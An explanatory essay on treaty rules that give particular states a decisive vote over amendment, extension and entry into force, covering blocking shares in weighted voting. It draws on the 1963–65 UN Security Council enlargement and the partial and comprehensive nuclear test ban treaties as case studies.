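# Treaty rules that require the consent of particular states: amendment, extension and weighted voting, and their use in an AI agreement

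## How a treaty can give certain states a decisive vote

A multilateral treaty is an agreement between three or more parties, usually states, that binds them under international law. Governments expect such treaties to last, so they include rules for later decisions about changing the text, extending the treaty and running any organisation it creates. Often each party has an equal say in those decisions, but under some treaties a decision fails unless particular states agree to it. This is a designated-party consent rule, and a state whose consent it requires is a designated party. The best-known example is in the UN Charter, which cannot be amended without the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Versions of the rule also appear in a nuclear test ban, in the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (which lends to governments in financial trouble),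 and in recent draft agreements on artificial intelligence that would give a veto to the United States or China.

Treaties usually include such a rule because a powerful state will more readily join a body that cannot outvote it. The drawback is that unequal votes expose weaker members to decisions that serve the strong. This trade-off recurs throughout Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey whose author disclaims expertise in the field.

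### What the parties decide, and in what order

Signing a treaty does not normally make a state a party to it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a signature shows that a government intends to proceed and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state usually consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which it does by depositing a document of formal acceptance with the treaty's official keeper (often the UN Secretary-General). Many governments need a vote in their legislature first. The treaty enters into force, or becomes legally binding, once it meets a condition in its text. The statute of the International Criminal Court required 60 ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in an annex, no matter how many others ratify, and it has still not entered into force.

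Once a treaty is in force, the parties may want to amend its text or, if it is due to end on a set date, extend it for a further term or indefinitely. Most of their decisions are more routine, such as budgets, new members, elections to a council and adjustments to technical limits. The voting rule can differ from one type of decision to the next. According to Forethought's summary, the World Bank's main lending arm decides ordinary business by a majority of the votes, while an amendment needs 85 percent. A state can therefore hold a veto over a treaty's text but not over its daily operation, or the reverse.

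An amendment passes through two stages, adoption and ratification, and a treaty can require consent at either. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a text. For an amendment, this usually means a vote at a conference. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Each state then decides separately whether to ratify, generally without a deadline. A government can vote for an amendment and then leave it unratified for decades because the legislature will not pass it or the ministers have changed.

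If the rule requires a designated party's vote at adoption, that party has to withhold its vote in front of the other governments to stop an amendment, but if the rule requires its ratification, it can stop the amendment by doing nothing.

An amendment can become even harder to ratify as more states join the treaty. When a treaty requires ratification by some fraction of the parties, the Secretary-General counts all current parties, including those that joined after the amendment was adopted. With 100 parties, a two-thirds rule requires 67 ratifications. If 30 more states join before the amendment enters into force, it requires 87.

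### The ordinary rules

Unanimity is the oldest rule, and it gives every party a veto. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) quotes Lord Robert Cecil, a British delegate at the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, who held that international decisions had to be unanimous "by the nature of things". When Zamora wrote, NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, still required unanimity. Many other bodies decide by consensus, adopting a text without a vote if nobody objects. Zamora calls this a type of informal unanimity, but less obstructive than the formal kind. Members mostly agree on what the organisation is for, and they know that formal voting rules will protect their vital interests if consensus breaks down.

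Majority rule spread from the technical unions of the nineteenth century, where governments had ceded little and the delegates tended to be experts. It can require a simple majority (more than half) or a supermajority (a larger share, such as two thirds). Under either, a state can be bound by a decision it opposed. Forethought reports that in the decades after the Second World War about 45 percent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting, in which states hold different numbers of votes. These figures are a simplification, since one organisation often has different rules for different bodies. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the major systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing a system that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects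 each member's legitimate interests.

A third option is to let a majority adopt an amendment but bind only the states that accept it, so that no state can stop the others from going ahead. The United Nations handbook gives several examples. An amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, enters into force once three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for parties that have accepted it. The landmines convention of the same year works similarly, but with a threshold of a simple majority.

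For many treaties, letting an amendment bind only the states that accept it avoids the problem of vetoes, but this approach has two limits. First, some provisions must be the same for every party. A council cannot have eleven seats for the states that accepted an amendment and fifteen for the rest, so a change to its size or to the distribution of votes has to bind everyone or no one. Second, in a treaty that restricts a dangerous activity, an amendment may achieve little without the states most engaged in that activity. If 79 of 80 parties accept a tighter limit, but the eightieth carries out most of the activity, the amendment is in force and little has changed. The eightieth state has no formal veto, but it still decides whether the new limit covers most of the activity.

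### Naming states, setting a criterion, weighting votes

The simplest way to single out a state is to name it in the treaty. The UN Charter names its five permanent Security Council members, and an annex to the 1996 test ban treaty lists the states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. Naming states prevents later disputes about which ones qualify, but the list reflects a judgement made when the treaty was drafted. If the balance of power changes, the list can usually be changed only by amendment, and the states on it may have to agree.

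A treaty can set a criterion for which states qualify, so that the list is not fixed. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has used one for a century. Its constitution gives governments 28 of the 56 places on its Governing Body and reserves ten of those 28 for the members "of chief industrial importance", without naming them. The Governing Body decides which members these are after an impartial committee has considered the question. Under Article 36, an amendment to the constitution needs ratification by two thirds of all members, including at least five of the ten. Any six of the ten can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it, but no single one can.

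In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the ten reserved seats. To enter into force, it must be ratified by at least five of the ten states that would lose a guaranteed seat. It was still not in force in 2026, when the organisation scheduled a *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment*. This requirement may not be the only cause, since two thirds of all members must also ratify the amendment, which is hard to achieve. But a 1997 amendment that left the reserved seats alone did enter into force eighteen years later, on 8 October 2015, according to the ILO's edition of its constitution (ILO, 2021).

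When a treaty selects states by a criterion, the argument also shifts to which states meet it. The ILO's ten chief industrial members sit on its Governing Body, which decides whether they keep that status. According to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body decided in the spring of 2026 to make a new determination of the chief industrial members, asked for a proposal on a committee of experts, and put the decision on its agenda for November.

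Weighted voting can give a state a veto without the treaty naming that state or a category it belongs to. Each state holds votes in proportion to some measure, and a state with enough votes can defeat a proposal alone. Zamora traces the practice to the commission for navigation on the Rhine, established in 1804, which weighted votes when it chose its chief inspector. The early International Institute of Agriculture let each state choose its level of contribution, which determined its voting power. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use a formula to calculate economic strength, while commodity agreements often count exports and imports. In the old European Economic Community, governments negotiated the weights. If weights are recalculated as circumstances change, a state can gain or lose a veto without any amendment to the treaty.

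A variant, the concurrent majority rule, protects groups of states by requiring separate majorities in two or more groups, so that no group can carry a decision over the opposition of another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer has such a rule for "adjustments", the decisions that tighten its phase-out of chemicals already under control. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of all the other parties. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after official notice. Because adjustments don't require ratification, a state cannot avoid one by declining to ratify it, and any protection the treaty offers must come from the voting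 rule.

Under the original protocol, the two thirds instead had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users a collective veto. In the *London Amendment* of 1990, the parties replaced this test with the two separate majorities and set up a fund to help developing countries comply.

Suppose 150 parties vote, of which 110 are developing countries and 40 are not. Two thirds is 100, so the developing countries could reach it without help. But the rule also requires a majority in each group, so they need 21 of the other 40, and 20 votes against from that group, about 13 percent of the total, are enough to block. The developing countries gain nothing from their own separate majority here, because 51 of them voting no would already prevent a two-thirds majority. The extra requirement therefore helps the smaller group most. Weighted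 votes can produce much the same result. As Zamora describes it, the 1973 agreement behind the African Development Fund gave 1,000 votes to the African members together and 1,000 to the contributing countries together, so any decision that needs more than half of all the votes needs some from each side.

### When a share of the votes is a veto

The condition for a veto by weight is short enough to derive. Let *q* be the share of the votes that a decision needs, and *w* the share that one state holds. Suppose the state votes no and everybody else votes yes. The yes side then has 1 − *w*. The decision fails if 1 − *w* is less than *q*, which is the same as saying

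*w* > 1 − *q*.

A share that meets this condition is a blocking share. The examples below come from three World Bank Group rules that Forethought lists.

| Required share (*q*) | A state blocks alone with more than | Example of a decision with this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33.3 percent | Increasing members' subscriptions at the Bank's fund for the poorest countries |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | Adding directors at the Bank's main lending arm |
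| 85 percent | 15 percent | Amending the main lending arm's founding agreement |

A state with 18 percent of the votes can veto decisions in the last row but not the others. Drafters can therefore give a state a veto, or take one away, by changing the threshold without changing the state's share of the votes. The International Monetary Fund's 85 percent rule is the usual example.

A state with exactly 15 percent of the votes cannot block a decision that requires 85 percent, because the other states hold exactly the 85 percent needed. If the rule requires *more than* 85 percent, that state can block. Staying away has the same effect as voting no if the rule counts all the votes in existence, but if it counts only votes cast, absence increases the share held by each state that votes. For example, a state with 30 percent of all votes cannot block alone under a two-thirds threshold. But if states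 with 15 percent of the votes stay away, it holds 30 of every 85 votes cast, or about 35 percent, and can block.

The same formula applies to equal voting. With 190 parties, *w* is about 0.5 percent, so a single state can block a decision only if the threshold is above 99.5 percent, which in practice means unanimity. With five parties, each holds 20 percent of the vote, so an 85 percent threshold, which would be a supermajority among 190 parties, requires unanimity and gives every party a veto.

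A blocking share differs from a veto by name in two ways. First, other states can combine their votes to form one. At an 85 percent threshold, three states with 6 percent each can together block a decision, just as a single state with 18 percent can, whereas no coalition of ordinary members of the Security Council can assemble a permanent member's veto. Second, a blocking share can shrink as other states grow or new members join, until it is too small to block. Neither device lets its holder pass a decision alone. That requires a share of at least *q*, which is far larger than a blocking share. Formal models of voting measure how much influence lies between being able to block a decision and being able to pass one alone.

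### What happens when the parties cannot agree

A veto stops a decision. How this benefits the veto holder depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to the treaty if the parties reach no decision.

Suppose that forty states agree to limit some dangerous technology, and that any later decision needs the consent of one of them, state A. The effect of A's veto depends on what happens to the limits if the parties decide nothing. If the limits lapse after ten years unless the parties extend them, A can end the treaty for all forty states by refusing to consent to an extension. If the limits continue indefinitely unless the parties amend them, A's refusal keeps them in place, even if the other thirty-nine states want something stricter.

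Whether a state should have a veto therefore depends partly on what happens if it refuses consent. A veto is most valuable to a state that can accept the default outcome. If the treaty is about to lapse, and A would mind this less than the others would, A can demand an exemption, money or a concession on an unrelated dispute in return for its consent. Withholding a required consent to win concessions is called hold-up. A can try this even if it doesn't want the treaty to end, as long as it can make the others believe it might let that happen. If the treaty continues by default, A cannot end the existing limits by refusing consent, but it can block changes to them long after they are out of date. For a fast-moving technology, that may be nearly as bad as losing the limits.

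A state that dislikes a treaty may also be able to leave it. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which typically sets a notice period. Where there is none, according to the United Nations handbook, a state can withdraw with the consent of all the parties, or by giving at least twelve months' notice and showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Withdrawal normally frees only the state that leaves. The others remain bound to each other, even if their number falls below the minimum that was needed to bring the treaty into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the treaty lapses, however, all the parties are freed at once. A designated party that wants to end its obligations therefore has a strong reason to prefer refusing an extension, since withdrawing would leave its rivals legally bound but bring it the blame for leaving.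 In practice, withdrawal can also lead to the end of restraint on all sides, because when the state that leaves is the one whose conduct the treaty was mainly about, the remaining parties may see little point in holding back and withdraw too.

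## The UN Charter: amendments that need all five permanent members

The UN Charter founded the United Nations in 1945 and gave five states permanent seats on the Security Council, the body with primary responsibility for international peace. These states are China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can block any non-procedural Council decision by voting against it. Each also has a separate veto over Charter amendments, which it exercises by withholding ratification.

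Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, sets two conditions for amending the Charter. Two thirds of the members of the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, must adopt the amendment. Two thirds of all members, including every permanent member of the Security Council, must then ratify it. With 193 members, each threshold is 129. An amendment that meets both conditions binds all members, even those that opposed it. The permanent members have no special vote in the Assembly, so it could adopt an amendment and open it for ratification even if all five voted against it.

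Article 109 provides a second way to amend the Charter, through a general conference to review it. Two thirds of the General Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council can together call a conference, so no single permanent member can block it. But the conference's proposals need the same ratifications as any other amendment, and no such conference has ever met.

### The enlargement of 1963 to 1965

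In 1945 the UN had 51 members and the Security Council had eleven, five permanent and six elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. By the end of 1963 the UN's membership had more than doubled, and over half of its members were in Africa and Asia. These states could normally count on only two of the six elected seats, plus an occasional turn in a third.

African and Asian governments pressed hardest for a larger Council, but the text that passed began as a Latin American draft for thirteen seats. The two groups merged their proposals on 16 December 1963, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting*. More than fifty states, nearly all African or Asian, proposed raising the number of seats to fifteen and the votes needed for a Council decision from seven to nine. Africa and Asia would get five of the ten elected seats, Latin America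 two, Western Europe and others two, and Eastern Europe one. In return, the African and Asian states promised to leave the existing Latin American seats alone for a year if ratifications were slow.

The sponsors knew that they did not have the permanent members' support. At the same meeting, Algeria's delegate asked any government that could not support the text to abstain instead of voting no. He argued that ratification would take up to two years, and that a government or parliament would find it harder to reverse a no vote than an abstention. Egypt's delegate made a similar argument to the Soviet Union, whose objection concerned ratification and so gave it no reason to oppose adoption.

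The next day France and the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to postpone the decision until everyone could agree. Ethiopia's delegate replied that the African states had negotiated for more than six weeks and wanted their position on record, and that further talks could follow the vote. According to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), the resolution passed by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The only permanent member to vote for it was the Republic of China, which had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and ruled from Taiwan but still held China's seat. The ratification dates below come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

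| Permanent member | Vote on 17 December 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| Republic of China | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

In the Assembly, the French and Soviet votes against the amendment counted no more than those of Cuba and Mongolia. But the amendment could not take effect until all five permanent members had ratified it. By the end of June 1965 about 80 states had ratified, more than the 76 then required, but France, the Republic of China and the United States had not. The amendment entered into force on 31 August, when the United States deposited its ratification, one day before the date by which the Assembly had asked members to ratify.

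### Why all five ratified

All five permanent members had said in 1963 that they favoured a larger Council. Their stated objections were about procedure, timing and size. The British delegate said that the amended text went further than the earlier proposal and that his government needed time to study it. France argued that a decision without unanimous support would delay enlargement and could upset the Charter's delicate balance. *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, contains the American explanation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in a report to the president that agreement on the numbers had come too late and too suddenly for proper study. He told the senators that the United States had also abstained because there had been no chance to consult the Senate, to which the committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright,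 replied that he had never heard of such deference before.

The Soviet objection was harder to meet. The Soviet Union held that China's seat belonged to the People's Republic of China, in Beijing, and that no amendment could be lawful without Beijing's approval. It therefore did not count the Republic of China's vote, and its delegate told the Assembly that no permanent member had supported the resolution. He also reported that Beijing would rather redistribute the existing seats than add new ones. Albania, which sided with Beijing, disputed this and read out a Chinese news agency report accusing the Soviet Union of using China as a pretext.

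Beijing weakened the argument. In September 1963 it had told some African and Asian governments that the size of the councils and its own claim to a seat were separate questions. By 1965 it had announced that it would not object to the amendments even if they came into force before it regained the seat. Rusk told the senators that Moscow had not explained its change of position, but he had no doubt that it was related to the Soviet view of the African and Asian states. This is a plausible guess. A state that presented itself as the champion of newly independent countries would have badly damaged its standing with them by blocking their main demand on a point that Beijing no longer pressed. The dates also suggest a coordinated decision, since Cuba, Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania, which had all voted no, ratified in the seven weeks before the Soviet Union did.

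Rusk stressed that the amendment left the United States' seat and veto untouched. He calculated that, with the Western European and Latin American members on its side, the United States would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the new majority of nine, and none to block a decision. The old Council had been slightly more favourable, because the four permanent members outside the Soviet bloc, two Latin American members and one Western European member made up exactly the seven votes needed. The United States was therefore giving up a little influence that it expected to lose anyway.

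This expectation probably explains more than the stated reasons do. If the permanent members refused to ratify, the Council would still have six elected seats, but the Charter didn't fix which regions held them. The Assembly filled the seats by a two-thirds vote, and African and Asian states made up 61 of its 114 members in 1965, far more than the third they needed to block any candidate. Rusk warned that without an enlargement they would "move in rapidly" on the existing seats. The seats were already contested in December 1964, when, as the United Nations yearbook records, the Assembly divided one two-year term between Jordan and Mali, on the understanding that both would serve in full if the ratifications arrived in time.

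The December 1963 vote mattered because it set a single text and a deadline, which left each permanent member to decide whether to be the one that blocked it. Such pressure does not always work. In 1991, supporters of a wider nuclear test ban forced an amendment conference over American and British opposition but got no amendment. In 1965, the permanent members stood to lose little by accepting the change and more by refusing it.

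### Why no second enlargement has followed

Two more amendments have entered into force since 1965. The first, in 1968, adjusted the rule for calling a review conference to match the larger Security Council. The second, in 1973, enlarged the Economic and Social Council, where no member has a veto, from 27 members to 54, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. Neither affected a permanent member's seat or veto.

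The Security Council still has fifteen members, although the UN has gained about 80 members since 1963. Governments have formally discussed another enlargement since the 1990s, and since 2009 they have done so in a process called the Intergovernmental Negotiations. On 28 July 2026 the General Assembly again carried these talks over to its next session. India's ambassador said they had gone through seventeen cycles with no end in sight, according to Prokerala's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026). The report attributes much of the deadlock to Uniting for Consensus, a group of thirteen states led by Italy and including Pakistan, which it says has used procedure to prevent the adoption of a negotiating text.

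In October 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also opposed text-based negotiations, deadlines and piecemeal reform until the parties reach a clear consensus, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He called for a single package that would give priority to Africa. Requiring consensus is a much stricter test than Article 108, under which 129 states could adopt an amendment even if the other 64 disagreed. If the talks can produce a text only by consensus, dozens of states could stop an amendment before the permanent members have to take a position on it.

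No permanent member has therefore used its veto over ratification to block an enlargement of the Council, but the veto may still discourage governments from trying. *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform* (Louis, 2026) reports on Annalena Baerbock's last news conference as president of the Assembly, in September 2026. She welcomed the fact that states had proposed different options for the first time, but conceded that agreement among the five was "not really realistic". Fear of a veto cannot fully explain the lack of reform, though, since the sponsors in 1963 went ahead after two permanent members had asked them to wait. Those sponsors also had a proposal that nearly all of them supported, which today's reformers lack.

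Current proposals also go further than the 1963 amendment, which added only elected seats. Several governments now want new permanent seats, but they disagree about whether these should carry a veto. India argues that new permanent members without one would be second-class, according to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class* (2026). Each new veto holder could defeat the existing five members' proposals in the Council. Even a new permanent member without a Council veto could block future Charter amendments unless the drafters also changed Article 108, which requires ratification by "all the permanent Members" and does not limit them to the original five. Under the current wording, if six permanent members were added, any later amendment would need ratification by all eleven.

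A country's regional rivals have their own reasons to object to it gaining a permanent seat. Elected seats rotate, so a state that misses out can stand again, but a permanent seat for one country in a region may end its neighbours' hopes of equal standing for good.

### What happens to a list of names

Article 23 of the Charter lists the permanent members by name. When the enlargement took effect, the amended article published by the United Nations (1966) still listed "The Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", and both names are there today. No amendment was required for the government in Beijing to take over the Chinese seat in 1971 or for Russia to take over the Soviet seat in 1991.

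In China's case, the dispute was over which government represented a state that was already a member. The Republic of China argued almost as if Beijing were applying to join. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1963, its representative pointed out that the Charter opened membership to "peace-loving" states, and objected that the Communist government had waged war against the UN. Admitting a new member would have required a recommendation from the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto it, but the Assembly could decide by itself which government to seat. Opponents of the change wanted that decision to require a two-thirds majority instead of a simple majority. In October 1971 the Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative by 76 votes to 35, which met both thresholds. The United States voted against but had no veto in the Assembly.

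Russia took the Soviet Union's place at the UN without a vote. As the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin told the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, including the seat on the Security Council. Most of the other former Soviet republics had endorsed this, and no member state objected. The UN now lists the Soviet ratification of the 1963 amendment under "Russian Federation".

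Replacing a government is easier than adding a state because it doesn't change the Charter's text. Other governments only have to decide who may act under a name already on the list, either by an Assembly vote or by raising no objection, and the number of vetoes stays at five. To add a state, they must agree on which one, win 129 votes, and then obtain 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members.

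A required consent can still be in doubt when governments dispute who may give it for the named state. After the 1963 amendment entered into force, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary declared the Republic of China's ratification void. Taken strictly, their position would have meant that the amendment lacked a ratification it needed from one permanent member. The three states avoided this conclusion by noting that Beijing did not object. The Republic of China insisted that its ratification was valid and that the amendment depended on it.

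The list of permanent members has survived a revolution and the break-up of a state. However, the other members cannot remove a permanent member that loses its power, because the amendment would need that member's ratification.

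## The test ban treaties: the 1991 attempt to amend over American and British opposition

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and they gave themselves more control over amendments than the permanent members have over changes to the UN Charter. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions if the radioactive debris stays within the borders of the state responsible, and all three governments kept testing underground for decades.

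Article II sets out the amendment procedure, and the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) reproduces it. Any party may propose an amendment. If at least a third of the parties ask for a conference to consider it, the three founding governments, called the Original Parties, must convene one. The amendment passes if a majority of all the parties, including all three Original Parties, vote for it. It binds every party once a majority of all the parties, again including all three, have ratified it.

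An Original Party can therefore block an amendment at both adoption and ratification, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block a Charter amendment only at ratification. But an Original Party cannot prevent the conference from being held. The treaty has no end date, so underground explosions would stay legal if an amendment failed, which suited any government that wanted to keep testing. Without the veto, a majority of states with no nuclear weapons could have outlawed American testing, and the United States could have escaped the ban only by withdrawing from the whole treaty on three months' notice.

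### Forcing a conference

Article II was "overlooked", according to Peace Magazine's *Bold New Conference for Test Ban by Amending Existing Treaty*, until Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of national legislators, built a campaign on it in the mid-1980s to turn the partial ban into a full one. Talks between the nuclear powers had stalled under President Reagan, although the preamble of the 1963 treaty set the goal of ending all nuclear weapon tests "for all time". On 5 August 1988, the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia formally proposed an amendment to extend the ban to underground tests.

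The treaty then had about 116 parties, so the sponsors needed 39 requests for a conference. Faille, who worked for the parliamentarians' network, describes the search for them in *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!* (1989) and credits Mexico's UN delegation under Alfonso García Robles, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, with leading it. Togo made its request after a nun in New York wrote to its president. In March 1989 Tanzania and Papua New Guinea took the total past one third of the parties, and the Original Parties had to convene a conference that two of them opposed.

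The amendment conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, with Ali Alatas of Indonesia as president (UN, *Amendment Conference of the States Parties*, 1991). Johnson's history of the test ban negotiations, *Unfinished Business* (2009), reports that the United States and the United Kingdom made it clear they would block any amendment banning underground tests, and that supporters then fell back on a more modest text. This text authorised Alatas to keep the issue on the diplomatic agenda and left open the possibility of reconvening the conference. It passed by 74 votes to 2, with the United States and the United Kingdom against and 19 abstentions, mainly from NATO states. A month later, a British minister told the UK Parliament (1991) that the majority had acknowledged the complexity of the issues and given the president a mandate to consult.

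The American and British votes could not stop this decision because Article II requires the Original Parties' consent only for an "amendment to this Treaty". Asking the president to hold consultations neither changed the text nor created new obligations, so the decision was procedural and needed only an ordinary majority. The Security Council veto likewise does not apply to procedural decisions. If the 74 states had been voting on the amendment itself, they would have exceeded the 59 votes needed for a majority of the 116 parties, but the amendment would still have failed. The majority could keep the question open indefinitely but could not adopt a ban, because the sponsors would have faced the same two vetoes if Alatas had reconvened the conference.

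### The conference and the testing moratoria

By October 1992, less than two years after the conference, Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing. Johnson attributes the three decisions to causes other than the conference.

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet moratorium on testing on 5 October 1991, after a mass protest movement in Kazakhstan had opposed the test site there and Greenpeace had published radiation readings from the other main site, in the Arctic. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, shortly after the Greens, campaigning for a test ban, had won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections. France had never joined the 1963 treaty, so it had no vote at the conference and an amendment would not have bound it.

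Congress imposed the American moratorium against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. Senator Mark Hatfield had supported a freeze on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, and Senator James Exon had reportedly been shocked by the devastation at the Nevada Test Site in 1991. The French decision helped Hatfield recruit 53 co-sponsors. He attached the moratorium to a spending bill that also funded projects in several states that mattered in the coming election, including Bush's own state of Texas. Bush could only sign or veto the whole bill, and he signed it on 2 October 1992. The law halted tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium indefinitely, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

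Britain had to stop testing as well, because it tested in Nevada. It already had a device in a shaft there and had planned at least two more tests. Britain could still veto amendments and so keep its right to test under the treaty, but it no longer had a site where it could do so.

Johnson writes that the conference's open-ended mandate gave Alatas and other non-aligned diplomats leverage over the next few years, and that campaigners used the occasion to give governments technical evidence that inspectors could detect underground tests. She coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign at the time, so she knew the events at first hand but was an interested party. Even so, she does not describe the conference as playing a direct part in any of the testing moratoria. The conference also drew little press coverage, because war in the Gulf was about to begin. It probably helped to keep diplomats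 engaged with a full ban, but the nuclear powers stopped testing because of pressure at home.

### Why the new treaty lists 44 states

Governments negotiated the full ban as a new treaty, so they did not need the consent of the three Original Parties that Article II required for an amendment. The talks opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which then had 38 members and took every decision by consensus. They gained importance in 1995, when governments tied a promise of a test ban to the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions everywhere, but it enters into force only after 44 listed states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it.

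Many delegations would have preferred the test ban to enter into force after a set number of ratifications, whichever states they came from. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they had just finished, required 65, and Japan suggested 30 for the test ban. The United States wanted to require ratification by the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. China, Russia and the United Kingdom insisted on adding India, Israel and Pakistan because these three had nuclear capabilities and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

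The argument for including all eight was that nearly every other state had already given up nuclear weapons, so a test ban without these states would achieve little. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, said that simply requiring a certain number of states to join would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would be among them. According to Johnson, China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Russia may have feared that China would stay out if India did. Britain also thought that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then join to avoid being isolated.

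In March 1996 the British delegation proposed a formula that covered exactly these eight. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping India, Israel and Pakistan with the five would amount to recognising them as nuclear powers. Arab governments had the same worry about Israel, while India and Israel objected to being singled out. The negotiators therefore looked for a criterion that would include the eight without appearing to aim at them. They first tried hosting a key station in the treaty's monitoring network. India responded by withdrawing its stations, which reduced the network's coverage and removed one of the few ties between India and the treaty.

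The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, then combined two tests. A state would be on the list if it took part in the Conference on Disarmament, which had just expanded to 61 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded it as having a research or power reactor. The wording excluded Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to delay the treaty. The drafters wrote the resulting 44 names into an annex, so the list does not change when a state closes its reactors or builds its first one.

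### India's objection and the search for a way round it

India had repeatedly warned the other negotiators. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in June 1996 that India would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join the treaty. In July she said that any countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

By August, India seems to have wanted mainly to be off the list of states whose ratification was required, so that it could stay out without being blamed for blocking everyone else. It had earlier proposed that the ban take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, which looks like hold-up. But in August it apparently dropped that condition and asked for a simple threshold of 65 ratifications, whereas a government seeking concessions in return for its consent would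 have wanted the treaty to depend on it.

Ramaker had also tried to prevent a missing ratification from blocking the treaty indefinitely. Under his proposal of 20 June, if the strict condition remained unmet after five years, the treaty would enter into force once 75 states had ratified it. Any of those states could first demand a conference, where a two-thirds majority would decide whether to go ahead. China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected the idea immediately. The governments that favoured more flexibility, including the United States, had paid little attention to the question until that month. At a summit in Lyon at the end of June, Clinton spoke to the British prime minister, John Major. The British government told Weston to make some concessions, but by then the text was almost final.

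The strict states might not have walked away. Johnson cites a former American official who recalled a Russian memo suggesting that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the recollection is accurate, Moscow could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India, Israel or Pakistan, and Ramaker gave way to a demand that was partly a bluff. But one person's memory is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Ramaker didn't know of any such memo.

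In August 1996 India blocked consensus in Geneva. Supporters of the treaty took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Going to the Assembly avoided India's veto over adoption, just as the procedural vote of 1991 had avoided the American and British vetoes, but India still had to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force.

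### Nine missing ratifications

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It was still not in force because it lacked ratification by nine of the 44 listed states. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine, as Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains. Indonesia was the most recent listed state to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021).

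Negotiators considered several other rules in the 1990s. The table applies four of them, and the one they adopted, to the ratifications of 2026.

| Condition for entry into force | States missing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any 30 states (Japan) | None |
| Any 65 states (India, August 1996) | None |
| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers (Sweden) | China, Russia, United States |
| The five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan (United Kingdom, March 1996) | The same three, plus India, Israel and Pakistan |
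| The 44 listed states (adopted) | The same six, plus Egypt, Iran and North Korea |

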